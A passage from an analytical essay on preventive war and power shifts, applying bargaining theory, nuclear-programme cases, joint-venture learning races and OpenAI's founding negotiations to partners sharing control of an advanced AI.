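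The second approach is closer to the theory, so its result should probably count for more. But the data may be too crude in both studies. Levy points out that the standard index of national power, which adds up things like soldiers, steel and population, misses the changes that frightened governments most. It would barely change when Russia completed a railway, when Czechoslovakia agreed to sell arms to Egypt in 1955, or when Iraq worked on a nuclear weapon. Measuring the cause badly tends to make its effect look weaker than it is.

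A weak average effect is also roughly what Powell's model predicts, because only shifts larger than the surplus should cause wars, and such shifts are uncommon. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid shifts in economic power as "exceedingly rare". A study that pools thousands of small shifts with a handful of large ones may find only a weak average effect even if every large one led to a war.

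Levy, after decades of work on the subject, can't think of any war that the preventive motive was enough to cause by itself. He prefers to call prevention a motive rather than a type of war, because most wars have several causes. For example, Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 partly because Egypt was buying Czech arms, but also because Israel's leaders thought another war was inevitable and had failed to get enough arms of their own.

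### Longer and deadlier wars

A shift in power may also make a war longer and deadlier. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) asked why about 10% of the wars of the past two centuries caused 86% of all battle deaths. He argues that battles can settle a disagreement about who is stronger, but winning a few of them doesn't remove a state's fear of decline. A state that fears decline therefore has to fight on until it has crippled its rival or the decline has happened.

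To test this, he measured how far one side's power had fallen relative to the other's in the ten years before each war. The data set covers 103 wars, and the main tests use 77 to 86 of them. He then estimated how wars would differ after a small prior shift (10th percentile) and a large one (90th percentile), holding terrain, military strategy and other factors at typical values.

| | Small shift before the war | Large shift before the war |
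| --- | --- | --- |
| Median length | Under 2 months | About 6 months |
| Wars lasting more than a year | About 6% | More than a third |
| Wars killing more than 10,000 soldiers | About a quarter | More than half |
| Wars killing more than 100,000 soldiers | Under 1% | About 10% |

The gap is wider for wars that ended in a settlement. After a small shift, these wars typically settled within about three months. Weisiger estimates that after a large shift, fewer than a quarter would settle within two years. But conquest came sooner after a large shift. He expected this because states that fear decline tend to try risky plans for a quick victory.

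The effect held up across many versions of the test, though it was not statistically significant when Weisiger left out all other factors. The measure also errs in both directions. It gives a low value to the Crimean War, although Britain feared what Russia would gain by taking Constantinople, and a high value to the war between Vietnam and Cambodia, where no clear evidence shows that anyone feared decline. Because Weisiger studied only wars, his results can't show that shifts in power cause wars or that the declining side attacks.

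His data give some support to Powell's suspicion that ordinary growth is too slow to cause a breakdown. In the median war, one side's relative power had fallen by about 24% in ten years, which would take two evenly matched states from 50–50 to roughly 43–57. If the chance of winning followed those shares, it would change by seven percentage points in a decade, while the running example needs a change of 11 to 14 points before the partners can next renegotiate. So most of these wars probably had other causes, or the leaders feared something the index doesn't measure.

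Weisiger also describes how a preventive attack can make later agreements impossible. The attacker claims it had to act because its rival planned to exploit its growing strength. A rival that had no such plan concludes that the attacker is inventing excuses and is aggressive by nature, so no treaty with it would be worth signing. The rival may then insist on unconditional surrender. Similarly, if A seizes the weights because it expects B to abuse a lead that B never meant to abuse, B has good reason to think A will break any future agreement too. A dispute that began over relative power could then become one about whether to deal with A at all.

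### Declining without a fight

*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) notes that power shifts have only sometimes led to war. It argues that leaders of declining authoritarian states have preferred preventive war, and that no democracy has ever started one. Levy thinks this is too strong, but he finds it plausible that democracies are more reluctant. Their leaders face the political consequences of a war fought now, but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors.

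The clearest peaceful case is Britain's decline relative to the United States around 1900. Britain chose retrenchment, cutting its commitments to fit its reduced means. In 1901, for example, it gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America. American growth was fast by historical standards but gradual enough for Britain to adjust one concession at a time. Similarly, A might give up its say over uses of a shared AI that matter little to it and keep its veto over retraining.

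Britain also chose not to fight Germany in the mid-1930s, but for a different reason. Levy and Norrin Ripsman found that British leaders expected the shift in Germany's favour to be temporary, so they appeased Hitler while they waited for their own rearmament to catch up. Scott Silverstone adds that when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, British leaders also feared that even a successful attack would produce an unstable peace that few people would regard as legitimate. British leaders were wrong to expect the shift to be temporary, and many people have since argued that Britain and France should have attacked in 1936.

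Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". A declining state has other options, such as finding allies, buying arms or reviving its economy.

But it is hard to know how often declining states choose peace, because successful bargains leave few traces. A cabinet that considers attacking and then accepts a concession may leave only a few memos that nobody looks for, whereas a war produces archives, memoirs and histories. Some of the most dangerous shifts in power may also never happen, because the threat of attack deters states from arming, as in Debs and Monteiro's model.

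Leaders' own explanations don't settle the matter either. A government that wanted territory can say afterwards that it had to stop a growing threat. A government with a real preventive motive may hide it, as German leaders did in 1914, when they wanted a war with Russia but insisted on letting it mobilise first so that it would get the blame. A database that records who fired or moved troops first could therefore miss the preventive motive. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, locates the motive in what leaders believe about their own decline. Historians can sometimes reconstruct those beliefs from private papers, but they are usually beyond the reach of statisticians.

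### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes offer a closer test. Acquiring a bomb almost immediately makes a state much harder to attack or threaten. Its rivals can usually see this change coming, and a successful strike on a key facility may delay it by years. In Powell's terms, acquiring a bomb causes a large shift in power between one negotiation and the next.

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. The United States debated striking North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994 but didn't. It also let the Soviet Union and then China build nuclear weapons, although both were hostile and the shift in power was enormous. American leaders gave Iraq's nuclear ambitions as a main reason for the wars of 1991 and 2003, but Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The second war shows how hard it is to interpret claims that a war is preventive.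 The fear may have been sincere but mistaken, or it may have helped win support for a war that American leaders wanted for other reasons.

A preventive motive can exist long before a state acts on it, as the case of Iran shows. Iran's enrichment programme became public in 2002, and Israeli leaders debated a strike for years. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, after Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah in Lebanon. That timing fits Levy's view that the motive is strongest when a state expects to win with little harm to itself.

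In *Unfair Fights*, Schub argues that an attack is most likely when the declining state starts out much stronger than its rival, and he tests this on 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programmes. Fearon's model treats the cost of fighting as fixed, but attacking a weak state usually costs less than attacking a strong one. The outcome is also more certain, so a cautious government has less reason to hold back. For both reasons, a smaller shift in power is enough to start a war when the rival is weak.

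His estimates support this. He puts the chance of preventive conflict at 16% for a pair as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq, and 21 percentage points higher for a pair as uneven as the United States and Iraq in the 1990s. He presented these results on a research poster and acknowledges the problem that states don't start nuclear programmes at random. A weak state may avoid starting one if it expects a powerful rival to attack, and the states that start anyway may be unusual in other ways. Still, he finds that the danger is lowest near equality, the reverse of what power transition theory predicts.

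The running example gives a similar result if the value destroyed by a break depends on how unequal the partners are. Suppose B's chance of winning a break is only 10% today. If a break destroys a tenth of the AI's value, A breaks the agreement when it expects B's chance to rise above about 22%. But if A can push B out while destroying only 2% of the value, the threshold is about 13%, so B's chance can rise only slightly before A prefers to break. A large company that shares an AI with a small one might therefore end the partnership sooner than two equals would, even though the small partner can do it less harm.

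The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Governments know roughly where the nuclear threshold lies, and attacking a rival that has crossed it is extremely dangerous. Nobody knows whether advanced AI has such a threshold, so it is harder to predict when a party that is falling behind would think it had its last chance to strike. Levy notes that a strike may not be worth the risk if the target could rebuild within a few years. An AI project would be harder to set back, because its owners can keep copies of the weights in several places and its engineers would still know how to train the next model.

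## Would a party falling behind in AI attack, sabotage or walk out?

As far as the public record shows, no government has yet attacked a rival's AI project to slow it down. The debate about whether one would rests on theory and on comparisons with nuclear weapons. Most participants accept that a state falling behind would have a motive to attack preventively. They disagree about how much power AI will bring, how suddenly, and whether an attack could keep a rival from gaining that power without unacceptable consequences for the attacker.

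### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will answer any aggressive bid for AI dominance with sabotage. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power strikes first because the other could still strike back. The AI Safety Newsletter, published by the center Hendrycks directs, explains why rivals would want to stop a state from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The state may keep control of the AI and undermine its rivals' security, or lose control and endanger everyone. The threat of a cyberattack might be enough to stop the project.

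This applies Debs and Monteiro's argument about arms programmes to AI, and it has the same weakness, since a state can't deter a project it can't see.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the risk of attack is a reason not to race to superintelligence. It says a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, can't tell how far the project has got, or still expect to win. Rivals that don't understand the stakes aren't racing, so there is no need to race against them. Rivals could probably track a project this large through its electricity use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. And a rival that still expects to win must be so close behind that the leader has no time to spare for safety. The paper also cites a war game about such a race, in which the states that had fallen behind regularly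 ended up in direct military conflict.

### What a decisive advantage would change

A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case of Powell's power shift. Suppose A and B are equally strong states, and everything they compete over is worth 1 per period, or 20 in all. If B will have a decisive advantage next period, it can then take everything without a fight, so A can get at most today's 1 by waiting. Fighting today gives A an even chance of winning whatever the war leaves, so A does better to fight unless the war would destroy more than 90% of what is at stake.

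The answer is very different if A's nuclear weapons still protect it. Suppose B could then secure only 60% of the total. A could get up to 8.6 by waiting, so a war that destroyed more than 14% wouldn't be worth fighting for A.

The 90% figure also assumes that A considers being dominated by B as bad as being destroyed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote a passage in which Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A government that could imagine a tolerable life under B's dominance would accept much less risk.

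Fearon's work on preventive war underlies much of this debate, yet he doubts that AI would bring so large a shift between nuclear powers. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that disarms the other side or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads all at once. That takes thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse, and the target can add decoys. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled in the way drugs are.

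Fearon concludes that faster economic growth wouldn't let a state with AGI conquer or easily coerce a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion, and American pressure hasn't made it give them up. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people who control the weapons. He also thinks an AI that only weakened nuclear deterrents could set off a costly and dangerous arms race.

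Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that humans asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas asking how humans could defeat them. Fearon's engineering arguments seem strong to me for AI that speeds up familiar military work, but much weaker for AI that far surpasses human scientists. Governments' beliefs matter more, though, as the RAND analyst Karl Mueller stresses in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, so the danger remains if governments disagree with Fearon.

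His argument also covers only conquest and coercion over vital interests. Nuclear weapons don't protect a country's share of a joint AI project, and companies have no nuclear weapons. B could gain the power to dictate the terms of a shared AI while both partners' territory stayed safe.

The size of the shift also depends on how far the loser falls behind. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, points out that America would not gain supremacy just by crossing some capability threshold a week before China. If Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, China probably won't lose its place as a great power. Katzke and Futerman similarly think that a decisive military advantage would need a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress.

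### Does speed make an attack more likely?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, gives a framework for judging the danger. Its four variables, as reproduced in the newsletter Import AI, are the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three fit Powell's model closely. The fourth matters because A gains little by waiting if it doesn't expect peace to last.

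They judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. It is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first mover. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's. That fits Schub's finding about uneven rivals, because the state with the monopoly is the declining party but is still far ahead and can attack from a position of strength.

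Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who also contributed to the Perry World House volume, thinks fast progress could be safer. In her view, the danger is a long, murky period before AGI in which states misread each other's capabilities and intentions. If progress were quick and visible enough for rivals to follow, they would make fewer mistakes.

In the running example, though, accurate information saves the deal only if A overestimates B, and can end it if B really is about to pull ahead. A faster rise by B makes this worse, because A may tolerate a rise spread over five rounds of negotiation but not the same rise in one.

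### Could an attack work?

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that sabotaging an AI project would be relatively easy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, disputes this. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to start a war over, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, though they think the standoff needs stabilising measures.

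Smaller attacks are easier to imagine. Mueller lists targets that include power lines, chip factories, the models themselves and the people who build them, and methods that range from missiles to subtle sabotage, assassination and propaganda. States have used or considered nearly all of these against nuclear programmes. Some would take so few resources that even a tiny chance of success might justify them. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a party that is behind, because it would accept losing its own less valuable assets to destroy its rival's more valuable ones. An attacker might also hope to stay anonymous, but attacks small enough to hide probably achieve less.

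Sabotage of this sort would only delay B's rise, so A would have to keep repeating it. To make such attacks even less worthwhile, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, whatever the pace of progress towards AGI.

A state could also steal the model. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a dilemma for the leader. If rivals can steal the weights, they keep pace cheaply and the leader gains little from racing. If they can't, they have more reason to attack, and tight security probably concentrates the project in fewer places, making it easier to hit. Mueller thinks China might be content to let America develop the technology first and then make better use of it, in which case it would want to spy on American laboratories rather than attack them.

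Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a superpower falling behind would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to picture either superpower going to war over apparently harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very fast. An AI race might also turn a crisis over Taiwan into war, since Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The science-fiction reason looks the weakest to me. The paper quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that believes this has already accepted the main premise of a preventive attack.

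Falling behind could also make a state race more recklessly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The leader may pause because it fears losing control of the AI, while the state behind uses the pause to try to overtake. The states are most tempted to rush when they are nearly level. If catastrophe would be bad enough, both prefer to pause.

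Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, but their optimism depends on the claim that even the winner of a race would do badly, because of war, loss of control or a dictatorship at home. In their model, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a state that thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 9, that threshold would rise to 50%.

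### Partners have cheaper ways out

Rivals with separate AIs have to break in to do each other much harm, but a partner in a shared AI already has access. It can call its engineers home, switch off the chips it supplies, copy the weights, refuse to approve new versions, or secretly train a private system using what it has learnt. None of this risks a nuclear war, and some of it may not break the contract.

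Cheap exits make the agreement more fragile because they shrink the bargaining surplus, as the table shows for the running example.

| Value that a break destroys | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining surplus | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Shares for A that suit both partners today | 45% to 55% | 47.5% to 52.5% | 49% to 51% |
| Highest chance for B next period that A will tolerate | 64% | 58% | 55% |
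| If B's chance is heading for 70%, the chance A must keep after leaving for this to pay | 44% | 38% | 35% |

When a break destroys only 2% of the AI's value, the ordinary losses from cooperation can also outweigh the benefit of staying together. If joint control slows the AI down enough to lose 3% of its value, the partners would do better apart from the start.

The last row covers the case where A leaves without stopping B's rise. Suppose the odds stay even for the first period after the break and then settle at a lower figure for A. If B is heading for 70%, A would fall from 50% to 30% by doing nothing. If a break destroys a tenth, leaving is worthwhile only if A prevents more than 70% of that fall. If it destroys 2%, preventing a quarter of the fall is enough.

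Taking a copy of the weights does nothing to prevent A's decline. If walking out brings a 2% loss, leaving with a copy gives A 6.08, while B can offer up to 6.97 if A stays. But if A also takes engineers without whom B reaches only 65%, leaving gives A 7.01, so A goes. B can't offer more, because once it has risen it could also walk out with little loss, and would therefore insist on a larger share.

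Whether a party leaves also depends on who bears the loss. A partner that withdraws its chips can use them elsewhere, while the other has to find new ones. Suppose A's departure still destroys a tenth of the AI's value, but all of the damage falls on B. The surplus is still 2, but A now leaves if B's chance will rise above about 58%, compared with 64% when they share the damage.

A declining partner can resist without leaving by stalling. Suppose B's rise depends on new versions of the AI, A can veto them, and going without updates loses 5% of the AI's value. Each partner then gets 9.5 instead of 10. A break that destroyed a tenth of the value would leave each with 9, so A stalls and B puts up with it. If a break destroyed only 2%, each could get 9.8 by leaving, so the veto would no longer be enough to keep them together. Even when a break would destroy much more, stalling probably can't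 last, because a model that nobody may update could easily lose a tenth of its value within a year.

### Which of these exits have people used?

Of the three responses, only staff departures have a long record in AI. For example, several senior OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021. Their departure shows how much know-how people can take with them without copying any files, although no principal had recalled them.

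In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. There seems to be no public case, however, of a joint owner of a leading model taking the weights and leaving. Withdrawing computing power to punish a fellow owner is also conjecture so far, although a partner that runs the data centre could plainly do it. Stalling is familiar in ordinary joint ventures, whose contracts often include terms for a deadlock, but nobody has publicly reported a veto holding up a jointly governed AI.

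Britain's atomic bomb is a precedent for the secret private build. Britain and the United States pooled their work on the bomb during the Second World War, but Congress ended the sharing in 1946, shutting out the weaker partner. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Britain needed almost six years to test one. A partner excluded from a shared AI might need much less time if it had kept its engineers and could buy the chips.

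## What happens in joint ventures when one partner learns faster?

Companies have shared projects with future rivals far more often than governments have. In a joint venture, two firms own a business together, often because each has know-how that the other lacks. One may know how to make a product cheaply, and the other how to sell it in a particular country. Once the manufacturer has learnt to sell there, it needs its partner much less. It can demand a larger share of the profits, buy the partner out or leave. If both firms expect this, each may try to learn the other's know-how first. Management scholars call this a learning race.

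Hamel (1991), in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, examined nine alliances in detail and found that some partners learn better than others, which changes their relative bargaining power. He also warned that stability and long life may be the wrong measures of a partnership's success. Inkpen and Beamish, in *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures*, use the same idea to explain why so many of these ventures are unstable, meaning that the relationship goes through a major change that at least one partner finds unplanned and premature. They argue that such changes go together with shifts in bargaining power.

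### Private and common benefits

How hard a partner races to learn depends on what it can do with the knowledge. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, distinguish two kinds of benefit. A firm earns private benefits by itself when it applies its partner's skills in business unrelated to the venture. Common benefits come from business related to the venture, where the firms use what both have learnt. Competition is most severe when a firm's ratio of private to common benefits is high.

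That ratio depends on the venture's relative scope, meaning how much of the firm's whole business it covers. Suppose the venture covers one market, which is A's entire business but only one of ten markets for B. B can use what it learns from A in its nine other markets, while A has nowhere else to use what it learns from B. Kapmeier (2003) explains in *Dynamics of Common Learning in Learning Alliances* that when only common benefits are at stake, the partners decide together how many people to assign, as if they were one firm. They assign more once they reach the first milestone, because the project is then worth more to both.

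An example simpler than Khanna and colleagues' model shows the effect of the ratio. A and B each lend the venture 10 engineers, who either work on the joint product or learn skills to take home. If a firm puts x engineers on the joint product, each partner gains 3√x. The other 10 − x engineers learn skills worth p√(10 − x) to their own firm, where p measures how useful the skills are at home. The firm gains the most when the number of engineers learning, divided by the number on joint work, equals (p/3)².

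| Ratio of private to common benefits (p/3) | Engineers on the joint product | Engineers learning for their own firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 |

Suppose A's ratio is 1/3 and B's is 3. A gets 13 in total and B gets 39. If B moved two more engineers to the joint product, A would gain about 2.2 and B would lose about 1. A could pay B 1.5 to move them and both would be better off, but A can't easily check what B's engineers are working on.

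*A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (2000) criticizes Khanna and colleagues for relying on simple economic models somewhat disconnected from how firms manage alliances. The example has the same weakness, because engineers working on a joint product usually learn from each other whether or not anyone planned it.

### Why would the slower learner join?

It is hard to see why A would enter a race it expects to lose. *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2020) addresses this objection with a model of the decision to share. Two firms first choose whether to share their knowledge, at some cost, and then bargain over the resulting product. No court can check whether a firm has shared what it knows, and neither firm can commit in advance to finishing the project. Each firm receives what it could earn by leaving, plus half of the bargaining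 surplus, less its costs.

Suppose the product is worth 20 and sharing costs each firm 3. After sharing, B could earn 16 alone and A could earn nothing. The surplus from working together is 4, which they split equally, so B gets 16 + 2 − 3 = 15 and A gets 0 + 2 − 3 = −1. A therefore refuses to share, and the two lose a joint gain of 14 after costs. In general, both firms share only if the product's value, less the total cost of sharing, is at least as large as the gap between what each could earn alone.

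In this model, the loss comes from A holding back at the start. B never leaves, and the partnership may survive but achieve less. Arora and colleagues give the example of Nypro, a plastics moulder that developed moulds for disposable contact lenses with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson. Nypro's senior managers opposed fuller integration of the two engineering teams because they feared that Vistakon would learn trade secrets, develop alternative technologies and press for lower prices in later contracts. Similarly, members of Sematech, a consortium of American chip makers, were reluctant to share their manufacturing methods, so the consortium dropped its plan to develop a complete production process and turned to spreading existing knowledge.

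Uncertainty about a product's value can make sharing easier. The firms can limit their losses by abandoning the product after a bad result, and they keep what they have learnt, but their gains from a good result aren't limited in the same way. Arora and colleagues show that a wider range of possible values makes both firms more willing to share, provided they learn the true value at the same time.

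### Trojan horses

In the 1980s, several American writers accused Japanese firms of winning learning races on purpose. Robert Reich and Eric Mankin warned in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1986 that joint ventures with Japan were giving away America's future. On this account, a Japanese firm used its venture to quietly learn its partner's skills, then bought the partner out or closed the venture and went on alone. Hamel argued that the Japanese side usually won because it was more intent on learning, more receptive and less open about its own methods.

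*‘Trojan horse’ or ‘Workhorse’* (Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow, 1999) tested the Trojan horse accusation by following Japanese firms' joint ventures in the United States. It identified 58 US–Japanese ventures that were manufacturing there in 1980. By 1989, the Japanese partner had bought out the American one in 13, the American partner had bought out the Japanese one in seven, ownership was unchanged in 21, and the partners had liquidated four. *Are Joint Ventures with Local Firms an Efficient Way to Enter* (Hennart, Roehl and Hagen, 2002) summarizes these counts.

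So 13 ventures fit the Trojan horse account, and 28 didn't. Counting the liquidations too, on the assumption that the Japanese partner caused them and then went on alone, raises the 13 to 17 at most. These figures cover only 45 of the 58 ventures, but nearly all of the missing 13 would have to fit the account to reverse the result. The Japanese side made 13 of the 20 buyouts, but it would make at least that many about one time in eight if each side were equally likely to buy.

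Of the 45 ventures, 24 changed ownership or ended, about 8% a year at a steady rate. That is a fair amount of turnover for partnerships with no fixed end, but far less than one would expect if most were races to learn that one partner soon won.

The test starts with ventures that were still running in 1980, so it misses any learning race that finished earlier. It also counts unchanged ownership as evidence against exploitation, but Hamel's warning about longevity suggests that a partner may be losing even in a stable venture. A Japanese firm might, for example, have kept its stake and overcharged the venture for parts. Hennart and his co-authors doubt that this was common, because the American partner could block decisions, contribute less or report the overcharging to the tax authorities. They accept, however, that a firm could keep the venture going while it used what it had learnt in a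 separate business, and that they can't rule this out with their data.

The 2002 paper therefore looked at growth instead. If joint ventures let Japanese firms capture American know-how, firms that entered the United States through one should have grown faster than firms that entered alone. Among 65 Japanese manufacturers, they didn't, whether Hennart and colleagues counted American employees, products or subsidiaries. The parent company's cash flow predicted growth much better. But the sample is small. Within the margin of error, firms that entered through a venture could have had anywhere from less than half as many employees as the others to about 40% more. Some firms may also have gained their partner's know-how while losing their own, which would hide both effects.

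European evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Do Japanese investors use their joint ventures with European partners in Europe* (2009), Ishii and Hennart followed, until 1996, every two-partner Japanese–European venture that was manufacturing in Europe in 1987. The outcomes fitted cooperative specialisation, in which each partner keeps doing what it does best, better than the Trojan horse account, in which a partner uses the venture to steal knowledge. The result is fairly strong because the method counts breakups for innocent reasons as evidence for the Trojan horse account. They found the same pattern in *Comparative evolution of Japanese–European joint ventures in Japan and Europe* (2010), which also covered ventures in Japan.

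Learning races therefore seem to be real but uncommon, and Arora and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the wider research. Their rarity doesn't make the worry unfounded, because firms that fear a race can stay out of the venture or limit what they share, as Nypro did.

### What firms do about it, and whether it would work for an AI

The faster learner can reassure its partner by learning less. In the example above, if B restricted itself so that it could earn only 12 alone, A would get 1 from sharing and B would get 13. Without the restriction, A shares nothing and B gets nothing. Arora and colleagues describe several leading firms that work this way. Toyota separates the consultants who help its suppliers from the division that buys from them, so that suppliers needn't fear that a consultant's visit will lead to demands for lower prices. Cisco's head of alliances recommended sometimes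 keeping a partner's information from Cisco teams that were developing similar technology. Intel had a laboratory with no products of its own support outside developers, and the laboratory's head stressed that outsiders had to be able to see the separation.

B could similarly bar the staff of its private AI projects from the shared one. B could remove the barrier if the partnership ended, but the know-how would arrive late, and in a field that moves this fast, a six-month delay might remove much of its value. The barrier would also have to cover the AI itself, because B could train a private model on the shared AI's answers (distillation) and so gain some of its abilities without talking to A's engineers.

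Splitting the work protects partners as long as neither can do the other's part. This may suit A if it supplies chips, electricity or land, since B will still need these however much it learns. It protects A much less if A supplies skilled engineers, because B can give more of A's work to the shared AI as the AI gets better at engineering.

The partners can also raise the common benefits. If these doubled in the engineers' example, B would put about three engineers on the joint product instead of one. *The Scope of Alliances* ranks choosing what an alliance covers among its managers' most important tasks. For a shared AI, the principals could agree that everything either of them builds with it belongs to both, which turns private benefits into common ones. But know-how about AI is useful almost everywhere, so a government with an army, a tax office and a health service would have to bring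 a great deal into the agreement, and it would probably leave out the army.

Exclusivity clauses reduce private benefits directly by forbidding the partners to run competing projects, sometimes for a period after the venture ends. In the example, a clause that cut B's private benefit from 9 to 3 would lead B to assign five engineers to the joint product instead of one. But such clauses are hard to apply to knowledge that people have in their heads. Cisco's head of alliances called this one of the most contentious issues in negotiating an alliance, and the problem would be worse for AI, where much of what a partner has to learn is general skill at training models.

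Arora and colleagues find that admitting a third partner can also make sharing possible where two partners would fail. This can work if the newcomer's knowledge overlaps with A's, because B then gains much less than twice as much from taking both firms' knowledge as from taking one's. In the example, A and a similar firm C would both share if the overlap reduced the 32 that B could otherwise earn by leaving both by at least 6. But the newcomer makes things worse if it could help B finish A's project after B pushes A out. So a third principal in a shared AI protects A best if it knows what A knows but wouldn't work with B without A.

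### Agreed prices and the help of a court

Joint venture contracts often specify what happens when a partner wants to leave. In one common arrangement, either partner may name a price, and the other must choose whether to buy or sell at that price. This encourages a fair offer, but a partner that can't raise the money can only sell.

A right to sell at a fixed price would do much to solve the commitment problem in the running example. Suppose A may sell its half of the AI to B at any time for 10. A can then safely wait while B grows stronger, because 10 is more than the 9 it would get by breaking the agreement now. If B's chance of winning a break rises to 70% and A asks for its money, B is left with 10 if it pays and 12.6 if it breaks the agreement. B therefore pays only if a court can make refusal cost it at least 2.6. Even then, the price might soon be out of date, because nobody knows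 what an AI will be worth in three years.

Some other contracts fail even with a good court. If B pays A to share its knowledge, A can take the money and share little, since the court can't tell how much A shared. A fee that B owes if the project ends early can also reward A for withholding. With a fee of 3, A would get 2 by sharing its knowledge and 3 by withholding it until the project collapsed. A larger equity stake works better, because A earns it only if the product succeeds. A will share if it receives at least three-quarters of the surplus of 4. But if B could earn 18 alone, the surplus would be only 2, and even all of it wouldn't cover A's cost of 3.

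The equity solution depends on B being unable to renegotiate the division later. Courts can hold companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI to the shares they signed for and punish the theft of trade secrets, but they cannot reliably do either to a powerful state.

AI also differs in how fast a partner can learn. In these studies, the ventures made manufactured goods and a partner typically needed years of contact between staff to absorb the other's methods, but copying an AI's weights may take only hours. The loser of an ordinary learning race also usually has other products to sell and other partners to choose from. A principal that loses its stake in a much stronger AI may find that nobody else offers anything comparable.

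## How have partners in AI companies handled shifts in control?

A lawsuit between OpenAI's founders has made public their private emails, which show what they feared from one another. Most joint ventures leave no such public record. In 2017, the founders tried to agree on who would own and control the company, while expecting its AI to become far more powerful within a few years. The same problem arose in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and in DeepMind's negotiations with its owner, Google.

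### What the founders of OpenAI wanted from each other

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. In May of that year, Altman had written to Musk that if AGI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Musk gave about $38 million over the next year and a half, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. By the summer of 2017, the founders had agreed that donations wouldn't cover the computing power they needed and that a for-profit company was the next step.

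OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails that followed in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* adds others from the court file. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was fighting Musk in court. But the two versions of the most important email differ only in minor wording and agree on everything about control.

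The founders thought the stakes of their bargaining were very high. In July 2017, Sutskever, who led the research, told Musk that OpenAI could probably build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He thought computers might be fast enough in as little as four years, and that finding the right algorithm would take two to four more. A month later, OpenAI's program beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this the "triggering event" for the next step.

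Musk asked for most of the equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, the go-between, sent him the others' concerns on 28 August. Brockman and Sutskever could accept Musk having nearly full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. But they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, with a guarantee that power would be spread more widely after two or three years, whatever happened to them. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that Zilis should encourage them to start a company.

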